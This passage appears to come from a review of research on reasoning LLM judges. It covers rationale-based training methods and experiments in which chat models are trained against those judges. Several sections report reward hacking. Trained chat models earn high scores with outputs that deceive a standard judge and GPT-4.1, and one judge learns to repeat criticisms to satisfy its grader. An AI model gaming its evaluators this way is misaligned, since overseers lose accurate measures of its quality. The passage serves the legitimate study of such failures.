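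Sun and colleagues published scores for two real rationales for choosing A in this pair. The first identified the conversion error and scored 0.98 overall. The second called B's "about 5 minutes" factually correct and cited A's use of the usual rounded speed of light as one reason to prefer it. It scored 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1.00 for decision support, with an overall score of 0.49.

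The perfect score for decision support is odd because the second rationale's main claim about correctness was false, and by definition only comparisons that rest on verified claims should count. In practice, the score seems to depend on the rationale's stated preference on each criterion.

To build training data, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments of each pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If the verdicts were mixed, they paired the best judgment with the worst, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. If all the verdicts were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst, but only if their scores differed by more than 0.25. They discarded pairs on which every verdict was wrong. They then trained the judges with supervised fine-tuning on the best judgments and DPO on about 8,000 pairs of judgments, about 3,000 of which differed only in rationale quality.

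For comparison, they trained judges on the same source data but selected the examples only by verdict:

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, DECERT | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, DECERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

The JudgeBench figures for these judges are position-consistent accuracy, so they can't be compared with those of Wang, Liu and colleagues. The public judge RewardAnything-8B scored 62.6 on JudgeBench in the earlier study and 51.1 in this one. Its RM-Bench scores differ by a similar amount, so the scoring rule is probably not the only difference between the tests.

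DECERT's gains on JudgeBench amount to 12 and 13 pairs. Part of the benefit may be that verdicts depend less on the order of the responses, though the training did not target position bias. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs that the Qwen judge got right in both orders rose from 53.6% to 62.9% after training. Its average accuracy over the two orders, calculated from the published figures, rose only from about 69.7% to 72.2%. The Llama judge's average accuracy rose more, by about 8 points.

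The results also depend heavily on how the three scores are combined. When Sun and colleagues used an ordinary average instead of the cube root, the share of RM-Bench pairs judged correctly in both orders fell from 52.9% to 43.0%, below the 46.7% of the judge trained only on verdicts. Yet the two formulas differed by no more than 5 points in detecting flaws that Sun and colleagues had planted in rationales. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that results may vary a good deal between training runs.

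### Whether a model can grade reasons

All four methods use a model to grade the judge's reasons, and that model can be wrong. Lai and colleagues had people grade 53 explanations by Qwen3-14B, and Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed well with the human grades (F1 of 0.90). GPT-5 mini, which graded critiques for RM-NLHF, correctly classified 42 of 49 when it could compare them with human critiques, but only 24 when it couldn't.

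Neither check covers explanations by a judge trained against the grader. Such training can teach a judge to exploit the grader's weaknesses, as RM-NLHF did when it repeated its criticisms. A grader may also favour reasoning like its own. In R-Align's tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, graded the explanations and had the lowest share of right verdicts with wrong reasons. Its share on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, and the next lowest was 11.7%, for GPT-5 with thinking.

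Sun and colleagues tested DECERT's grading by editing 2,000 judgments. The overall score dropped in 89.5% of cases when they invented evidence and in 92.0% when they reversed the verdict, but in only 67.4% when they removed key issues. It also dropped in 20.5% of cases when they added true but irrelevant details. The list of important issues is a weak point, because in a separate test GPT-4o mini's lists contained only 29% of the issues that people had identified. A judge can therefore score well on coverage while missing most of what people would notice.

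The best answer to this objection is the improvement on JudgeBench, where both Wang, Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found gains over verdict-only training. JudgeBench's labels come from automatic checks of the answers, so a judge can't score higher by writing reasons that please a grader.

### Whether the reference reasons are too narrow

As with Rationale Consistency, a judge gets no credit for a real flaw that the reference leaves out. Lai and colleagues accept that a pair can have several valid explanations but argue that this rarely matters, because strong models almost always match the references. Since a strong model wrote those references, the agreement may only show that strong models give similar reasons.

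DECERT provides better evidence. It trained its judge without human reasons, yet the judge's match with human points, measured by average precision, rose from 0.206 to 0.262. When the training left out pairs that differed only in rationale quality, the score reached only 0.221. So reasons that hold up as arguments overlap to some extent with the reasons people give. The overlap may not extend to subjective work, where Wang, Liu and colleagues' judge improved least.

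### Whether better reasons lead to better verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues changed only the reward, so their experiment is good evidence that rewarding reasons made verdicts more accurate. It doesn't show that the judge reached those verdicts through the reasons it wrote. The human points contain much more information than a label, and learning from them which faults matter could improve a judge's choice before it writes anything. The reward also lets the judge learn from cases where all its verdicts are right.

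DECERT has the same advantage, since a verdict-only method can't make training pairs when every judgment is correct. A useful control would train on the same 3,000 pairs but choose the preferred rationale at random. If accuracy still rose, the quality of the reasons would not be the cause.

Reasons can also improve without much change in the verdicts. Compared with verdict-only training, R-Align cut the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons by 17.7 points on HelpSteer3, but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. After training, DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier wrote better analyses but did not score proofs more accurately.

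Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations depend on the answers by editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. With DECERT, the Llama judge updated its assessment of that issue in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and the Qwen judge did so in 93.4%, up from 87.2%. The explanations followed the evidence more closely, but the judges could still have reached their verdicts some other way, and Sun and colleagues say they haven't ruled this out.

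## What happens when other models are trained against a reasoning judge

When a judge supplies the reward for training another model, its score on a fixed test such as JudgeBench can be misleading, because a mistake the judge rarely makes on the test can become its most common one during training.

Suppose a judge is right about 90% of a chat model's ordinary answers but always overrates one kind of bad answer, which at first makes up 1 in 500 of the model's answers (the numbers are invented). A test on the model's initial answers would put the judge's accuracy at 89.8%. But training the model against the judge reinforces the overrated answers whenever they appear, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Once they make up half of the model's output, the judge is right only 45% of the time, although its score on the original test hasn't changed.

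*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a formula for how far such training can help. Performance is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is how far training may move the chat model from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no gain and can do harm. More data raises this ceiling slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by about 12%. The formula doesn't distinguish between judges that reason and judges that don't.

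### The Meta and Yale experiment

Researchers at Meta and Yale compared the two kinds of judge in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard for what counts as a good answer. The experiment had four steps:

1. The standard judge reasoned at length about some 164,000 answers and scored each from 0 to 9.
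2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only the score. The reasoning judges learned to copy the standard judge's reasoning as well, and then trained with GRPO, which gave them more reward the closer they came to its score.
3. Three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The standard judge scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

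On a fixed test of 738 examples, both kinds of judge agreed closely with the standard judge. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

In training, the results were very different. Nearly all the chat models eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge they were trained against. But the standard judge's scores for models trained against non-reasoning judges rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but didn't prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

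When chat models were trained against the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their scores from the standard judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The scores of chat models trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still fell eventually, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

The standard judge gave high scores to a Llama chat model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and low scores to a Llama model trained against the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. But a developer who relied on the fixed test would have preferred the larger judge.

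Liu, Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller experiment with pairwise judges. The accuracy gap on the fixed test was wider, at 94.8% with reasoning and 90.0% without. Training against a pairwise judge took about six times as long, because the judge has to compare every answer in a group with the others.

### Which part of the training mattered

Further experiments varied how the judges learned or how much they reasoned. The last column shows how the standard judge's scores for the chat models changed during training.

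| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Scores from the standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, copied reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, GRPO alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8 billion, copied long reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, copied medium reasoning, then GRPO | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8 billion, copied short reasoning, then GRPO | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8 billion, GRPO alone | 86.0 | Fell |
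| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |

Three of these judges had an agreement of about 86, and each had a different outcome.

Writing out reasoning before scoring was not enough by itself. The judges trained with GRPO alone did this too, but their training included none of the standard judge's reasoning, and chat models trained against them declined much like those trained against non-reasoning judges. Chat models also improved little when the judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B model, which reasoned but had no training as a judge.

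For the rubric test, the standard judge wrote a list of criteria for each request, and the non-reasoning judge received that list during its own training and when it scored the chat models. Rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, and a trained one's from 87.8 to 89.7. The rubrics didn't stop the reward hacking, even though 89.7 was the highest agreement in the table.

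The amount of reasoning also mattered. The judges that copied short, medium and long reasoning wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment. Chat models trained against the short-reasoning judge learned to get high scores from it sooner than those trained against the medium-reasoning judge, and their scores from the standard judge then fell further.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that supervising the process of judging can be critical. I think their results also fit a less encouraging explanation. A judge that learns to copy a thousand tokens of reasoning per example learns far more about how the standard judge reasons than one that copies a single digit, and it may pick up the standard judge's mistakes as well as its strengths.

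### When the standard is itself a model

The chat models trained on reasoning judges earned their high scores with outputs that deceived the standard judge and other model judges.

A judge could be called reliable because it agrees with the standard on a fixed test, because models trained against it satisfy the standard, or because those models give better answers. The reasoning judges were reliable in the first two senses but not the third. Models could satisfy the standard without giving better answers because the standard didn't measure quality accurately.

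The reasoning judges' failure was worse in that it was harder to detect. Falling scores from the standard judge clearly showed the problem when models were trained against a non-reasoning judge, but models trained against a reasoning judge scored well with both judges, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the outputs.

A second model judge didn't detect it either. GPT-4.1 judged answers to creative-writing requests from Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, by comparing them with a baseline model's answers. One of the Llama chat models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. GPT-4.1 came from the same developer as the standard judge, but it used a different prompt and compared answers in pairs. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right, especially about answers from a model trained to score well with one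 of them.

Another experiment found nearly the opposite about reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge stories. Their standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which gave verdicts without reasoning. At every size, the thinking judges, trained with GRPO, were more accurate on the fixed test than judges fine-tuned to give only a verdict.

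Chat models trained against the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating than those trained against the thinking judges in seven of eight comparisons. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two of every three head-to-head matchups. The advantage was clearly above zero in five of the eight comparisons. Even within one training run, a more accurate judge didn't always produce a better chat model. A thinking judge from partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, produced a higher-rated chat model than a later version at 82.3%.

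These ratings also come from a learned model. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best-rated stages of training. It chose the story from the model trained against the answer-only judge in 42 pairs, which is too close to an even split to show which side was better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated chat model trained against an answer-only judge began with the same line.

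The two experiments differ in subject and training method, but in both, the most successful judges were the ones that most resembled the standard, and this resemblance may explain their success. The judges that did best with the reasoning standard had copied its reasoning, and those that did best with the bare-verdict standard gave bare verdicts. Thinking judges trained with GRPO alone did poorly in the first experiment and usually came second in the other. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result but haven't tested it. If resemblance is the explanation, neither experiment shows whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against.

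### Training against a judge when the answers are known

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked against a known correct answer, however persuasive the solution is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using judges that received each solution but not the correct answer. The judges gave no written reasoning, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. Wang checked the models' answers to 200 other problems, and the table gives averages before training and after 150 steps.

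| Judge | Model in training | Answers accepted by the judge | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

To rule out a faulty training method, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers and changed nothing else. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points on a set of 500 problems. The smaller model still did not clearly improve, so the judge alone can't explain its lack of improvement under the best judge.

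For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about how many pictures three people drew. The individual counts in the answer, 5, 8 and 28, are correct, but it gives the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that redid the addition would catch this error, but Wang didn't test judges that wrote out their checks.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers later. Across 12 pairings of judge and model, accuracy on existing answers had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the measure of how far training had fooled the judge. But this accuracy was only a rough predictor. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B started out almost equally good at judging the smaller model's answers, but after 100 steps Llama accepted 76% of that model's wrong answers and Qwen accepted 86%.

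### Judges trained on their reasons

If training on verdicts alone leads a judge to rely on superficial features, rewarding it for its reasons too might make it harder to exploit. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this by training a chat model against each of their two larger judges and scoring the chat models on Arena-Hard-V2. One judge had been rewarded for verdicts alone and the other for verdicts and reasons.

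| Chat model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a judge | 12.61% | 41.12% |
| Trained on the verdict-only judge | 19.10% | 62.00% |
| Trained on the judge rewarded for reasons | 21.22% | 69.08% |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but on hard prompts the margins overlap. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a judge rewarded only for verdicts learns to overlook. A program could test that by counting words. The published scores come from a model judge, on the same benchmark where Liu, Yu and colleagues' chat models scored well through deception. There is no evidence that these chat models did the same, but the scores can't rule it out.

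Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B, that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three fixed tests (HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE human preferences). A chat model trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive points, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

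Across the judges tested, verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the chat models' later performance (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of cases where both the verdict and the reasons were right correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). This is a promising sign that checking reasons can identify judges that will fail when used to train other models. However, there were few judges, and the one that failed badly could account for much of the strong correlation. The judges' verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 also ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which left little variation that could predict performance.

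R-Align, their method of rewarding reasons, also produced better chat models than verdict-only training. They measured this on eight benchmarks. Five have answers that a program can check, in mathematics, science, code and instruction-following, and three rely on model judges. The averages for each group are calculated from the published scores:

| Chat model (Qwen3-8B) | Five checkable benchmarks | Three model-judged benchmarks | All eight |
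|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on a judge | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Verdict-only judge, 8 billion | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| R-Align judge, 8 billion | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Verdict-only judge, 14 billion | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| R-Align judge, 14 billion | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

R-Align's lead over verdict-only training appears in both groups of benchmarks, so it doesn't depend entirely on model judges. On the checkable benchmarks, the lead was 1.7 points with the smaller judge and 1.2 with the larger. But all four chat models scored lower on those benchmarks than before training, and their overall improvement came entirely from the three benchmarks that model judges scored. Training on preferences often makes models somewhat worse at mathematics and code, and the chat models may really have become more helpful in conversation. Human ratings of those conversations would test that better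 than another model's scores.
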